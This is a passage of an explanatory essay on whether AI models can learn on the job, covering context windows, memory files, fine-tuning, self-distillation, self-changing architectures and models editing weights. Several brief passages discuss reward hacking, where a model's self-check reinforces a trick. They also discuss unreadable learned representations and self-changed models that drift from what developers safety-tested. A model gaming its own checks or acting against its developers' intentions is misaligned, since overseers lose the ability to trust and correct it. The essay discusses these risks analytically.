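The comparison also leaves out an objection to Patel's second premise. Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that a developer can teach a model once and copy the result into every job of the same kind. He adds that many employees bring in no net profit for years, so a firm that spent as much on training a model might get a much better one.

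In the earlier example, raising the model from 80% to 100% would be worth $20,000 a year for each job it does. Suppose the extra training costs $1 million. It would pay for itself in 50 years if it improved the model's work in only one job, in one year if it did so in 50 jobs, and in about two days if it did so in 10,000.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents as they gained access to an AI assistant at different times. Access raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. An earlier version of the study reported a 34% gain for novice and low-skilled agents and almost none for the most experienced and skilled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant passed on the best agents' methods, which would mean that some of what workers learn on the job can be copied.

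Agents with the assistant also learned faster, performing as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. According to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, agents who first received the assistant in their fifth month resolved about 3.2 issues per hour by their tenth, compared with about 2.6 for those who never had it. Software could therefore supply what a person would otherwise take several months to learn on the job, although people were still doing the work.

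The Danish survey gives a rough idea of how much of other jobs developers could copy in this way, because it also covered new hires who had done similar work elsewhere. On average, ten or more years of relevant experience cut the time to reach full productivity from 2.2 years to 0.7. The time fell from 5.9 years to 1.1 in jobs that take a novice five years or more, but only to half a year in jobs that take a novice one year.

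This suggests that most of the learning in the jobs that take longest to learn is general. That weakens Patel's second premise, that nobody can build the learning into a model in advance, at least where developers can find a way to teach the skill. But an experienced hire still needs about eight months in the new firm, slightly longer than Patel's estimate of six, so the survey supports him on firm-specific learning.

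Patel accepts that common tools are worth teaching once, and the same is true of common rules. A lesson about a tax form applies in thousands of offices until the form changes. Copying works poorly for knowledge of a single firm's customers, people and habits. Knowing that one client ignores emails but always answers the phone is no use elsewhere, and that knowledge goes out of date when the client hires a new finance director. The classifier for the biologist's slides has the same problem.

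Firm size also affects whether it is worth teaching a model what workers learn on the job. If thousands of support agents answer questions about the same products, a lesson that is useless outside the company may still be worth the cost of teaching to a model, because it applies to all of their work. A firm with one bookkeeper can't spread the cost this way, so the model would have to learn the firm's habits as cheaply as she does.

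## Can long context and written memory substitute for learning?

A bookkeeper learns a firm's habits on the job. A model might learn them by reading a record of the same work, with no change to its weights, if the record fits into its context window or into notes it can consult. Several prominent people in AI think this will be enough for most purposes, though their specific claims differ.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes furthest, arguing in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, his reply to Patel's first essay, that continual learning in Patel's sense does not matter for the path AI is on. He says developers only need to keep scaling today's systems to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free", as quoted in Transformer. He expects researchers to solve continual learning eventually, but thinks the solution will be a new type of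 AI rather than a better LLM.

In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei described in-context learning as a weaker and shorter-lived version of what people do on the job. He thinks that in-context learning and the broad skills a model gets from training may together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He is more confident that they would bring in trillions of dollars of revenue. He also said that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. In another interview that month, he doubted that continual learning was needed and suggested that leaving it out might be one way to keep AI safe.

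Amodei's main evidence is programming. Engineers who use Claude Code rarely complain that the model has not spent a year at their company, because it reads the codebase when it starts work. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code records the knowledge the work requires. Amodei replied that this supports his point, since the model gets from its context window what a new engineer takes six months to learn. He would handle the video editor's job similarly, by having the model study the owner's past edits and the public reaction to earlier interviews, then question the staff. This approach is limited by what the record contains, and an edit history shows that the owner cut a joke but not why.

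Mowshowitz places more importance on what users can build around a model. On thezvi, he proposes starting each session with curated examples of Patel's style. He would stop Claude Code from undoing an improvement by explaining the reason for it in a comment beside the code, where the model will read it before making changes. He doubts the result will look much like human learning, but he expects it to serve the same purpose.

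### From the whole session to a page of notes

Each substitute for learning would store the channel owner's rule against music under interviews, and his reason for it, in a different way.

A long context window keeps all of it. As the model reads, it stores a set of numbers for each token in the KV (key-value) cache. Before writing each new token, it compares the current position with the stored tokens and draws most on those that match best. The owner's complaint stays available word for word, along with the clip that provoked it. The model can also notice things nobody has stated, such as that the owner has trimmed forty slow openings without comment. But none of this outlasts the session. In an interview published by Snorkel AI (2026), Parth Asawa, who created *Continual Learning Bench*, points out that coding agents reread a user's whole codebase at the start of each new session.

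Compaction begins when the context window is nearly full. The model writes a summary, and the new window starts with only that summary and perhaps the latest messages. Shrinking a million tokens to 10,000 removes 99% of the text, and the model has to predict what will matter later. The losses accumulate because each summary draws on the previous one. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each compaction has a 35% chance of surviving ten.

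Retrieval keeps the record outside the window and brings in parts of it. Software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages of similar meaning. It converts the model's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and pastes them into the window. Researchers at Meta introduced the method in 2020, and ChatGPT and Gemini use it whenever they search the web, according to Transformer. The record can be enormous and its wording stays exact, but the model gets only what the search returns. A model about to add music to a conversation in a travel video will find the relevant rule only if it searches for one, and a search for "travel music" may bring up last year's licensing emails. Retrieval is also poor at finding a habit like the trimmed openings, because no single passage describes it.

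The model or its user can write a lesson in a memory file, such as "no music under interviews, because older viewers cannot follow the speech", and the software loads the file at the start of every session. The model does not have to remember to look for the lesson, and the user can correct a bad line in seconds. But the file has to stay short, since it takes up space in every session even when it is irrelevant, and it contains only what the model or user recognised as a lesson at the time.

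Written skills get around the length limit by splitting the material into procedures, each for one kind of task, such as preparing an interview for publication. Some include a small program. The model sees a brief description of each skill and loads the full text only when it needs it. After a failure it can rewrite the procedure, much as the bank's customer-service model did with its rules. But if it misjudges why it failed, it saves the wrong lesson, which carries over to every later session.

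A program can also supply an ability that the model lacks. In reply to Patel's saxophone comparison, Mowshowitz says he is confident that, with enough attempts and the right equipment, he could write a program that made a robot play the instrument almost perfectly. Patel's comparison assumes that the next student has only written notes and must play the saxophone herself. In office work, the model can often run a saved program in its next session, for example to reconcile two spreadsheets exactly the way the firm likes.

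Written notes also remain usable after a change of model. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz asks what learning on the fly would be worth if the model resets every two months. A firm would lose any weights adjusted for it when the old model was replaced, but the new model could read the old one's notes immediately.

The quality of the notes depends on the model that writes them, and developers could train for it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches a method in which a model finishes a task and writes notes and documentation. New copies then use those notes on the same task, on a similar one and on an unrelated one. In simplified form, the reward for the first model is

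R = S(same) + S(similar) + S(unrelated) − λL

where each S is a score, L is the length of the notes and λ sets the penalty for length. The similar task rewards lessons that carry over, and the unrelated task punishes notes that distract. The essay reports no results for the method. If it worked, the model would learn how to take notes before release and would need no change to its weights afterwards.

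### Six months of work, counted in tokens

To see how far current windows are from the six months of work that Patel imagines fitting into one, suppose that an employee reads, hears or thinks 200 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 125 working days:

200 × 60 × 8 × 125 = 12 million words

At about three words to four tokens, that is 16 million tokens. The one-million-token window of Anthropic's current models would hold nearly eight working days. This agrees with Amodei's remark that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning.

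Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reaches a similar figure, 12.5 million tokens over 125 days, by a different method. It assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000, and rounds the total up to 100,000. The total is much higher if the record includes what the employee sees. Epoch AI assumes 250 tokens per screenshot and two screenshots a second, so a million tokens cover about half an hour. In an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel estimates that an hour of video takes about a million tokens.

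The table applies these rates to six months of work, or 1,000 hours. Its last column uses Patel's figure of 320 kilobytes per token for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Record of six months | Tokens | Windows of one million tokens | Size of KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and thinking, Epoch AI's estimate | 12.5 million | 12.5 | 4 terabytes |
| Text at 200 words a minute | 16 million | 16 | 5.1 terabytes |
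| Video, Patel's rate | 1 billion | 1,000 | 320 terabytes |
| Two screenshots a second, Epoch AI's rate | 1.8 billion | 1,800 | 576 terabytes |

The KV cache is large because the model stores numbers for every token at every layer. Llama 3 has 80 layers, and for each token it stores a key and a value at every layer, each made up of 1,024 two-byte numbers. That comes to about 328,000 bytes per token (80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2), which is Patel's 320 kilobytes. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the cache outgrows them after about 440,000 tokens and is 37 times their size at 16 million. O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, conclude from this growth that systems which learn continuously must move information from tokens into weights. They work for Baseten, which sells computing services for AI models, so they have a commercial interest in the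 answer.

Computation also grows with the length of the record. In the standard design, writing one more token after 16 million takes 16 times as many comparisons as after one million. Reading all 16 million takes 256 times as many as reading one million, because that work grows with the square of the length. Keeping the cache avoids rereading the record but occupies memory for as long as the job lasts. Newer designs reduce memory use and computation by storing less per token or by comparing each token with only some of the others.

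Epoch AI reports that context windows have been growing 30-fold a year, and at that pace a 16-fold increase would take about ten months. Released models have not kept up that pace. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, could already take in two million tokens, twice as many as Anthropic's current models. Cost is one reason. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind decided not to release a version with a ten-million-token window because it was too expensive to run. When Patel complained to Amodei about the slow growth, Amodei answered that longer windows were an engineering problem with no fundamental obstacle.

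Text alone therefore needs a context window about 16 times longer than today's, which looks achievable within a few years. A complete visual record needs one at least a thousand times longer. Few jobs require every frame, so the window needed in practice lies between these sizes and depends on how much the software can discard without losing anything useful.

### Why quality falls in a long session

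A model may accept a million tokens and still use them badly. Epoch AI cites Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business and sometimes act erratically and lose large sums well before their context windows are full. Epoch AI also notes that in long chats a model can give too much weight to its earlier mistakes, so users prefer to start a new chat. These observations come from ordinary use and one simulation, so they do not show how much of the decline in performance is due to length alone.

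Part of the explanation lies in how a model divides its attention. Each comparison produces a score, and the model converts the scores into shares that add up to one. If one relevant token scores *a* points more than each of *n* irrelevant ones, its share is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + n)

If the relevant token scores 10 points higher than each irrelevant token, it gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 irrelevant tokens and about 2% among a million. It would need an advantage of about 17 points to get back to 96%. A real model makes many such comparisons at once, and irrelevant tokens do not all score the same, but the example shows why a model that can find a sentence in a short document may miss it in a long one.

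Training can teach a model to make sharper distinctions, so Amodei may be right that training on shorter contexts is to blame. But as Patel pointed out to him, training at full length means training on fewer examples for the same amount of computing. A reader commenting on Patel's 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site adds that nobody could train a model directly on sequences as long as a career, so developers would have to train on shorter ones and hope that the habits carried over.

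### What a record leaves out

Much of what an experienced employee knows is never written down. Another reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site describes a designer who left a company after more than 1,000 hours of conversations there, and whose replacement would need 6 to 12 months to become as productive. A summary of those conversations would include decisions but leave out most of the designer's sense of who needs persuading and how.

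Epoch AI accepts that summaries lose much of this, but thinks that larger context windows would reduce the need for them. A model could keep recordings as well as text, or keep part of its KV cache, which is much richer than a written summary. Epoch AI adds that firms would first have to digitise the relevant work and share it with the model. This is as hard as meeting the technical conditions, because colleagues may object to having their conversations recorded.

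Another objection is that adding more material to the context eventually stops helping much. A reader who says he has worked on long contexts for almost three years reports that the first few examples improve a model's work a lot, but that the gains then quickly taper off. He still thinks in-context learning is the right approach. He sees a person's whole life as one long session, and thinks models need better designs to make use of long sessions.

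Safelite's installers also made most of their gains in the first few months, so tapering alone does not distinguish models from people. The level at which improvement stops matters more. If a model levels off at seven out of ten because later examples repeat earlier ones, a more varied record might help. A longer record will not help if the remaining lessons are hard to draw from examples.

Patel objects that a context window stores experience without condensing it. He calculates on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that Llama 3's weights store about 0.075 bits per token of training text, while its context stores about 35 million times as much per token. He argues that compression is useful because it forces a learner to keep general ideas and discard particulars. He cites people who can recall tables of random numbers years later, and claims that remembering so much detail severely impairs their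 grasp of abstractions. NVIDIA makes a milder version of the point, noting that people improve with experience even though they recall its details imperfectly.

The comparison shows how much a model stores, which is a poor guide to how well it understands. A model that reads a firm's accounts already has general ideas about accounting in its weights, and may need the context window only for details specific to that firm. Patel's objection is stronger for jobs that require a general idea the model doesn't yet have. An editor who has cut 300 interviews may have a feel for pace that she applies to a documentary, while a model with 300 transcripts in its context window has to work out how they apply to a documentary each time.

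Some of that condensing could happen without changing the weights. Epoch AI suggests that models use idle time to review recent work and link it to what they already have in memory. The result could be a compact cache instead of a written file. Greenblatt, also commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, thinks that better continual learning may well develop from in-context learning, perhaps through internal representations that people cannot read. He warns that this would greatly increase the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. A memory file is cruder, but its owner can read it and delete lines from it.

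### Can a frozen model imitate a learner?

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that frozen weights impose a limit that no amount of context can overcome. He distinguishes information, which is used to keep track of what is going on, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking about the world. His example of a real learner is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that became an expert at board games by playing against itself. It started with random weights and changed them permanently after each round of play, so later lessons built on earlier ones. Byrnes thinks no system of notes could replace the 20 years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert.

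He asks the reader to imagine a new field of science, unlike anything in a model's training data, and a giant textbook on it in the model's context window. He thinks the model would be unable to understand, criticise or build on the field. For the same reason, he rejects Amodei's suggestion that longer context might be enough for a country of geniuses, at least if the geniuses had to work for a century cut off from the outside world.

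Byrnes uses the Atari game Breakout to dispute a possible argument for scaling, that an LLM trained on human writing could learn to imitate human learning along with everything else. A program that learns Breakout by trial and error starts from random weights and improves over a million steps. Suppose someone then trains a transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs, to predict each of the program's moves, freezes it, and lets it play. To keep improving as the program did, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight changes using only the temporary numbers it computes while running, which Byrnes thinks it can't do. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would find the original learning program and run it, but a transformer can only approximate that program as closely as its fixed computation allows.

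The same limit would apply to imitating people. Byrnes expects an LLM to imitate a man called Joe well, both as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying an introductory branch of mathematics, because the training data includes both kinds of people. He does not expect it to imitate the learning Joe did in that month in a way that would extend to years spent building a new field.

He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. He also mentions a 2022 paper by Laskin and colleagues reporting that a transformer trained on the learning histories of other programs could improve within its context, but he hesitates to take the result at face value. His claim about the textbook is a considered opinion that he has not tested. Developers train current models by imitation but also by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving a problem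 by any route, including one that nobody demonstrated. That might teach a model to learn better within a session, though anything it learned in the session would still have to fit into its temporary numbers.

How much this matters for employment depends on the job. A bookkeeper who joins a new firm already understands bookkeeping and mostly needs information, which a model could get from notes under Byrnes's argument. His limit applies to work that depends on ideas nobody had when the model was trained, or on skill that takes years to build. A commenter on his post asked whether an agent that saves its user's favourite colour in a database is learning continually. Byrnes replied that people could call it that, but it was not what he meant by "real" continual learning. The commenter objected that such a database could eventually hold the usable knowledge of a thousand textbooks not yet written.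 Byrnes leaves open whether developers could make an LLM learn continually by other means, but says the learning would then come from a program that gathered new data and kept training the weights.

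## Can a deployed model be trained on its own experience?

Developers could also keep training a released model on the work it does for customers, so that what it learns is stored in its weights instead of in notes. The hard part is turning one customer's few corrections into a lasting improvement without damaging the model's other abilities, and at a price the customer would pay.

### What goes wrong when training continues

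Training changes a model in many small steps. For each weight, a program calculates a gradient, which is the rate at which the model's error would grow if that weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − ηg

Here θ stands for the weights, g for the list of gradients and η for the size of the step. A toy model with two weights shows how such a step can damage an old skill. Suppose the gradients are (3, 1) for writing cooking titles and (−2, 2) for arithmetic, and η is 0.01. One step of training on titles lowers the title error by about 0.1, but it raises the arithmetic error by 0.04, since −0.01 × (3 × −2 + 1 × 2) = 0.04. The new data contains no arithmetic, so training doesn't correct this damage, which builds up over thousands of steps.

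IBM sorts the remedies into replay, regularization and added capacity. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. In the toy model, a step on both skills at once uses the combined gradient (1, 3), which lowers the title error by 0.06 and the arithmetic error by 0.04. The model keeps its arithmetic but learns titles more slowly. Regularization makes important weights harder to move. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

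penalty = (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

θᵢ\* is the old value of weight *i*, Fᵢ measures how much the old tasks depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding capacity means giving the network new parts for new skills and leaving the old parts unchanged.

Replay and regularization protect only the abilities that the developer thought to include. Using a larger model may not prevent forgetting either, since Transformer reports some evidence that larger LLMs forget more than smaller ones.

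Feedback at work is also a poor training signal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single reward covers everything the model did in an attempt. If a model writes 200,000 tokens in a week and the owner gives it one thumbs-up on Friday, training strengthens every choice it made, including the bad title on Tuesday that he fixed himself. Separating the good choices from the bad would take many comparable attempts, which is the problem Patel raised with court cases.

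Keeping what a model learns from each customer separate raises the cost further. Separate copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for 10,000 customers would take up 1.4 petabytes, and the provider would also lose the savings from batching many users' requests. Some firms may still find this worth paying for. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives the hypothetical example of a company paying for weights trained continually on its code, documents and internal messages, and notes that one senior engineer can cost more than $200,000 a year.

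### Small add-ons and shared updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) deals with much of the cost. A large part of a model's computation consists of multiplying by tables of weights. LoRA leaves each chosen table W frozen and adds the product of two narrow tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With B and A each 8 numbers wide, the add-on holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training changes only B and A, so a customer can remove the add-on to get the original model back, and a provider can share W between customers. LoRA suits small adjustments better than large new skills because an add-on of width 8 can change what W does in only eight independent directions. Google already lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way, according to Transformer.

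In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) measured how much a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B (494 million parameters), can take into its weights from a handful of examples. Each of six tasks, such as giving the capital of a country or the past tense of a verb, came with 16 worked examples. They then tested the model on new items with nothing in the prompt to explain the task.

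| Method | Average accuracy on new items |
|---|---|
| No examples and no training | 0.3% |
| 16 examples in the prompt, weights unchanged | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 86.5% |
| LoRA | 87.9% |
| Context distillation (training the model to copy its own answers from when it had the examples) | 88.0% |

Sixteen examples were therefore enough to move a lesson from the prompt into the weights with little loss. But the tasks were very simple, and the model could already do most of them once the prompt showed what was wanted, so the training mainly taught it which of its abilities to use. What it learned was also partly tied to the form of the examples. When Skianis and Likas reworded the prompt as a question and answer, the model scored 48% after a small gradient update to a single table of weights, against 89% with examples in its prompt. At work, a lesson from one request has to apply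 to later requests that are phrased differently.

The one published case that Patel cites of a product learning from live use is Cursor Tab, which suggests the next edit in the programming tool Cursor. He says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the model learns to predict which of its suggestions programmers accept, and that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Every user gives the same kind of immediate, clear feedback. A video editor who received ten corrections a day would need about 110,000 years to collect as many signals as Cursor Tab gets in one day.

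Cursor Tab therefore learns what programmers in general accept. Patel has not seen a product learn different things for different users this way, because one person's sessions contain too little data for current training methods.

### Turning a session into a weight update

A model usually learns more from an example in its context window than from a training step on the same example. On-policy self-distillation, which Patel named in June 2026 as a promising route to continual learning, tries to use the first kind of learning to guide the second:

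1. The model works through a long session with a customer and collects corrections in its context window.
2. One copy, the teacher, keeps that context. Another copy with the same weights, the student, starts without it.
3. The student attempts a task from the job.
4. At each token the student writes, a program compares the probabilities that student and teacher give to the possible next tokens.
5. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

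A common measure of the difference at one token is

D = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w)/q(w))

where p(w) is the student's probability for a possible token *w* and q(w) is the teacher's. Suppose the student is choosing whether to put music under an interview and gives "yes" a probability of 60%. The teacher, which has the owner's complaint in its context, gives "yes" 5%. D is then about 1.1. At a token where the two agree, D is zero and there is nothing to correct. The lesson therefore reaches the weights through the few choices it affects.

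Patel sees two advantages in self-distillation over reinforcement learning from checkable rewards, which are that nobody has to write a test of success and that the model gets a signal at every token instead of one at the end. He also prefers it to training the model to reproduce the session's transcript, since people do not get better at a job by memorising everything that happened. One weakness he mentions is that once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows from that mistake, and the teacher's feedback on the rest is of little use. In a variant called trajectory-refined distillation, the teacher rewrites the attempt from the error onwards.

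Patel gives no test results for the method on a real job. The context distillation that Skianis and Likas tested is closely related, and its score of 88.0% shows that the basic idea works on simple tasks in a small model. More seriously, the student can only learn what the teacher has picked up in context. If the teacher concluded from the owner's complaint that he dislikes all music, training would make that mistake permanent. Patel also wants one shared model to learn from every user, which would spread the ban on music to channels whose viewers enjoy it unless the model also learned when the rule applies.

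Patel's second idea, which he calls dreaming and considers much more speculative, would get more practice out of the same experience. The model would build a simulation of its work, try different approaches in it and train on what succeeded. His example is EfficientZero, a game-playing program that plays dozens of simulated steps for each real one. Patel says it would probably beat a person at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had spent two hours with it. He imagines a command that uses a huge amount of computing on such practice at the point where today's tools write a short summary.

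An Atari game has fixed rules and displays a score, but a simulated channel owner would have whatever tastes the model gave him. The model might therefore practise for thousands of hours to satisfy tastes that the real owner doesn't have. Sutton and Javed told Sequoia Capital that synthetic data is "a big mistake", which follows from their big world hypothesis. Their objection is weaker for software, where a copy of the real program can serve as the simulator.

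### Networks built to change while they run

The methods described so far train an ordinary LLM between sessions. Google researchers have also designed networks in which some weights change while the model is reading. In Titans, which they published at the end of 2024, a small memory network runs beside a larger frozen one. The memory network learns to return a stored value *v* when it receives the matching key *k*. For each new stretch of text it makes an update of this form:

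S ← βS − η∇‖M(k) − v‖²

M ← (1 − α)M + S

M is the memory network's weights. The first line measures how badly the network predicted the new value and turns the error into a correction S, which also includes a fraction β of earlier corrections. The second line fades old content at rate α and adds the correction. A fifth complaint about slow openings would barely change the weights, because the network already predicts it well, while a new kind of complaint would change them a lot. The developers train the larger network beforehand to set β, η and α sensibly.

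The memory stays the same size however much the model reads, so it avoids the growing KV cache that makes very long contexts expensive to run. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the largest Titans model had 760 million parameters. After fine-tuning, it answered more than 90% of questions correctly when the facts it needed were scattered through a million tokens of text. However, the model has to calculate gradients while serving users, and each user needs a separate memory, which makes batching harder.

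In November 2025 the same group presented Nested Learning, along with a model called Hope in which almost all the weights can change during use. Hope replaces blocks of frozen weights with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. If the intervals were 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, a million tokens of experience would change the fastest block 1,000 times and the slowest ten times. The fastest block picks up new material while the slowest preserves material that has persisted. According to Transformer, the design borrows from how the brain combines fast and slow rhythms.

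In the most relevant experiment, models learned to translate two languages with very little written material, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other within their context. An ordinary model lost much of its ability in the first language once it moved on to the second. The researchers also tested a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, in which they had replaced the frozen blocks with ones that keep updating, then trained the model on another 15 billion tokens. With three levels of these blocks, the modified model kept nearly all of its ability in the first language. The largest model they built entirely on the Hope design had 1.3 billion parameters. Standard transformers still beat Hope at recalling details from short texts.

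Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough. He said the idea already existed and the method probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". He thinks the problem is far from solved, mainly because people still prepare and package the training data and decide which parts of the model should update when. A system that learned as people do would collect its own data from its experience, work out what problem it faced and add new knowledge without overwriting the old. Liu says nobody has demonstrated this. He also warns that when several learning systems run at once, it is hard to tell which one caused an error.

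The Manchu experiment supports Liu on the first point, since the researchers chose the two languages, their order and the material. It tests whether a model forgets, but an employee also has to notice that there is something to learn. A reader of *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that the problem is a lack of suitable data. Developers train long-context models on books and documents, which rarely show someone failing, receiving feedback and doing better next time. If that is right, a design like Titans might learn much better after training on records of people improving in this way, although such records would be expensive to collect.

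These models are small, so it is uncertain whether the results carry over to the systems firms would use. The roboticist Chris Paxton compared Hope with Gemini 3 Pro, which by one estimate has a trillion parameters, and judged Hope far from useful for anything beyond toy tasks. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, published in early 2026, stated that no frontier model could yet learn by updating its weights after release. It predicted that this would change, partly because Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had mentioned that a future Gemini might use Titans. Ali Behrouz, lead author on the Nested Learning paper, doubted that his own results were enough.

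Sutton and Javed start from a different fault in standard training. A network that trains on one task after another gradually loses its ability to learn anything new, an effect called loss of plasticity, because many of its units end up contributing almost nothing. Sutton and several of his colleagues described a remedy, continual backpropagation, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. It adds a small routine to ordinary training:

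1. Keep a running score for each unit inside the network, based on how active it is and how strongly its output affects later units.
2. After each training step, pick a tiny fraction of the lowest-scoring units, skipping any that are too new to judge.
3. Give those units fresh random incoming weights, and set their outgoing weights to zero so that the reset does not disturb the network at first.

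In one test, a small image network learned to tell two objects apart, with a new pair for each task. Under ordinary training, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Continual backpropagation prevented the decline.

Sutton bases his claim that catastrophic forgetting can be cured on the ideas behind this algorithm. The published tests support the claim only indirectly, because they mainly measured how well a network learns new tasks, not how well it remembers old ones. The networks were also tiny compared with the system Oak Lab eventually wants to build, which would have a trillion parameters and keep learning while running on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain.

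### Can one model edit another's weights?

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a way to change a model's weights without training. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and asked it to improve that model's mathematics. Astra could run the small model a limited number of times but could not use gradients. It changed 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

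Most of that gain came from making Qwen3.5-0.8B less likely to repeat the same few lines until it reaches the length limit. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that 93% of the model's answers to the mathematics problems reached that limit before the edit and 33% after it. The edit also raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 21% to 62%, because the repetition had been spoiling those answers too.

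Astra could not do the same for Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops. The model's score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%, according to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* from the Chinese outlet IT之家. Takehi and colleagues accept that the edit removed an obstacle to an ability the model already had and could not supply one it lacked. A new employee's problem is usually that she lacks something she has to learn.

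Other researchers dispute how new the technique is. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is a special case of activation steering, a known method that pushes a model's internal signals in a fixed direction. Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, used them to find the direction associated with looping, and changed two layers to push the opposite way. Wang and colleagues credit Astra with one clever choice in inventing the texts, which worked better than the small model's real answers would have. Barry found that a standard optimisation method could choose the weights in a couple of runs of about a minute each, while Astra took about eight hours. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, said in the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra had probably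 learned the skill from earlier experiments by people.

Learning on the job depends on whether a model can write a new lesson into weights, and Skianis and Likas's experiment tests this more directly. They gave Astra and three other leading models the same 16 examples and had each edit the small Qwen model by hand. Astra's edits reached 92.6% accuracy, slightly above fine-tuning. But the editors already knew the tasks, as they would not know a firm's private habits, and they wrote extra examples of their own. When Skianis and Likas restricted them to the 16 examples, Astra's accuracy fell to 81.0%, below every fine-tuning method.

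The edits were also sensitive to wording. Accuracy for Claude Fable 5.1, one of the editing models, fell to 13% under the question-and-answer wording. When the researchers showed the editing models four wordings and told them that all four would count, average accuracy across the wordings rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording dropped from 93% to 84%.

Models can also edit their own weights. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion parameters proposes one or two changes, tries them on two batches of practice questions, and keeps them if it solves enough extra questions without doing worse on either batch. The edited model then proposes the next change. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) cites a similar result for a model with 27 billion parameters. The loop resembles learning from practice, but it needs questions with known answers, so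 it faces the same problem in jobs that provide none. *WeightBench* (2026), a test of how well language models edit networks, found that they are not yet precise enough to repair large language models without serious side effects.

### Is the gap with people one of degree?

Greenblatt, replying to Patel, treats models' weaknesses in self-checking and sample efficiency as matters of degree, which is a reason to expect steady progress even if none of these methods is a breakthrough. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, either because a colleague tells them or because they judge the result themselves, and then adjusting. Reinforcement learning could work the same way, with the model training on its colleagues' comments and its own judgments.

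Greenblatt specifies that a model's check on its own work has to stay reliable when the model is trained against it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 video titles, of which 300 are good, and approves all the good ones and 2% of the bad ones. It approves 314 titles, 14 of them bad. If those 14 share a trick, such as asking a question that the video never answers, training will strengthen the trick. The model will use it more often and keep approving the results, so the error will grow with practice. An employee who missed the same problem would eventually hear about it from a colleague or see viewers leave.

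Greenblatt estimates the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, and the largest training runs will soon use 10²⁷, about 3,300 times as much. If a model learned as much per operation as the best people, such a run would produce a vastly superhuman system. He infers that models must either learn less than people from each example or need far more computation to learn as much. If the second is true, learning on the job might be possible but would take much more computation.

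Even if models differ from people only in degree, the difference could be enormous. In Patel's account, the optimists concede that models are a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training. If that figure is roughly right, a tenfold improvement every year would take six years to close the gap. Developers may not need to close it, because they can pool data from many copies of a model, as Cursor Tab does with its users' data. Pooling helps least with lessons that matter to only one firm.

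Greenblatt acknowledged that there was no great evidence that reinforcement learning had recently become more sample-efficient. He pointed instead to AI companies' strong incentive to improve sample efficiency, papers claiming large gains, and a long record of training becoming more efficient in general. The companies do not publish the relevant numbers. He also thinks that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would have solved Patel's podcast tasks, and that developers have not offered this as a simple feature because easier improvements were available elsewhere. Matuschak's failure to get good flashcards by fine-tuning is a reason to doubt that it would have worked, although he did not use the automated training loop that Greenblatt has in mind.

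Greenblatt and Liu are partly addressing different questions. Greenblatt asks whether known methods can be made good enough to be useful, while Liu asks whether a system can work out for itself what to learn in an untidy world. A model that learned a firm's style from a thousand rated drafts would meet Greenblatt's standard for that task but not Liu's. Whether a model trained this way could replace a worker depends on how much of the job comes with rated examples like these.

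### The safety cost of a model that changes

Even if a method solved all this, the resulting model would no longer be the one that developers tested for safety. Choi warned about this at Davos, citing the basic rule of machine learning that mixing training with testing is "almost a sin".

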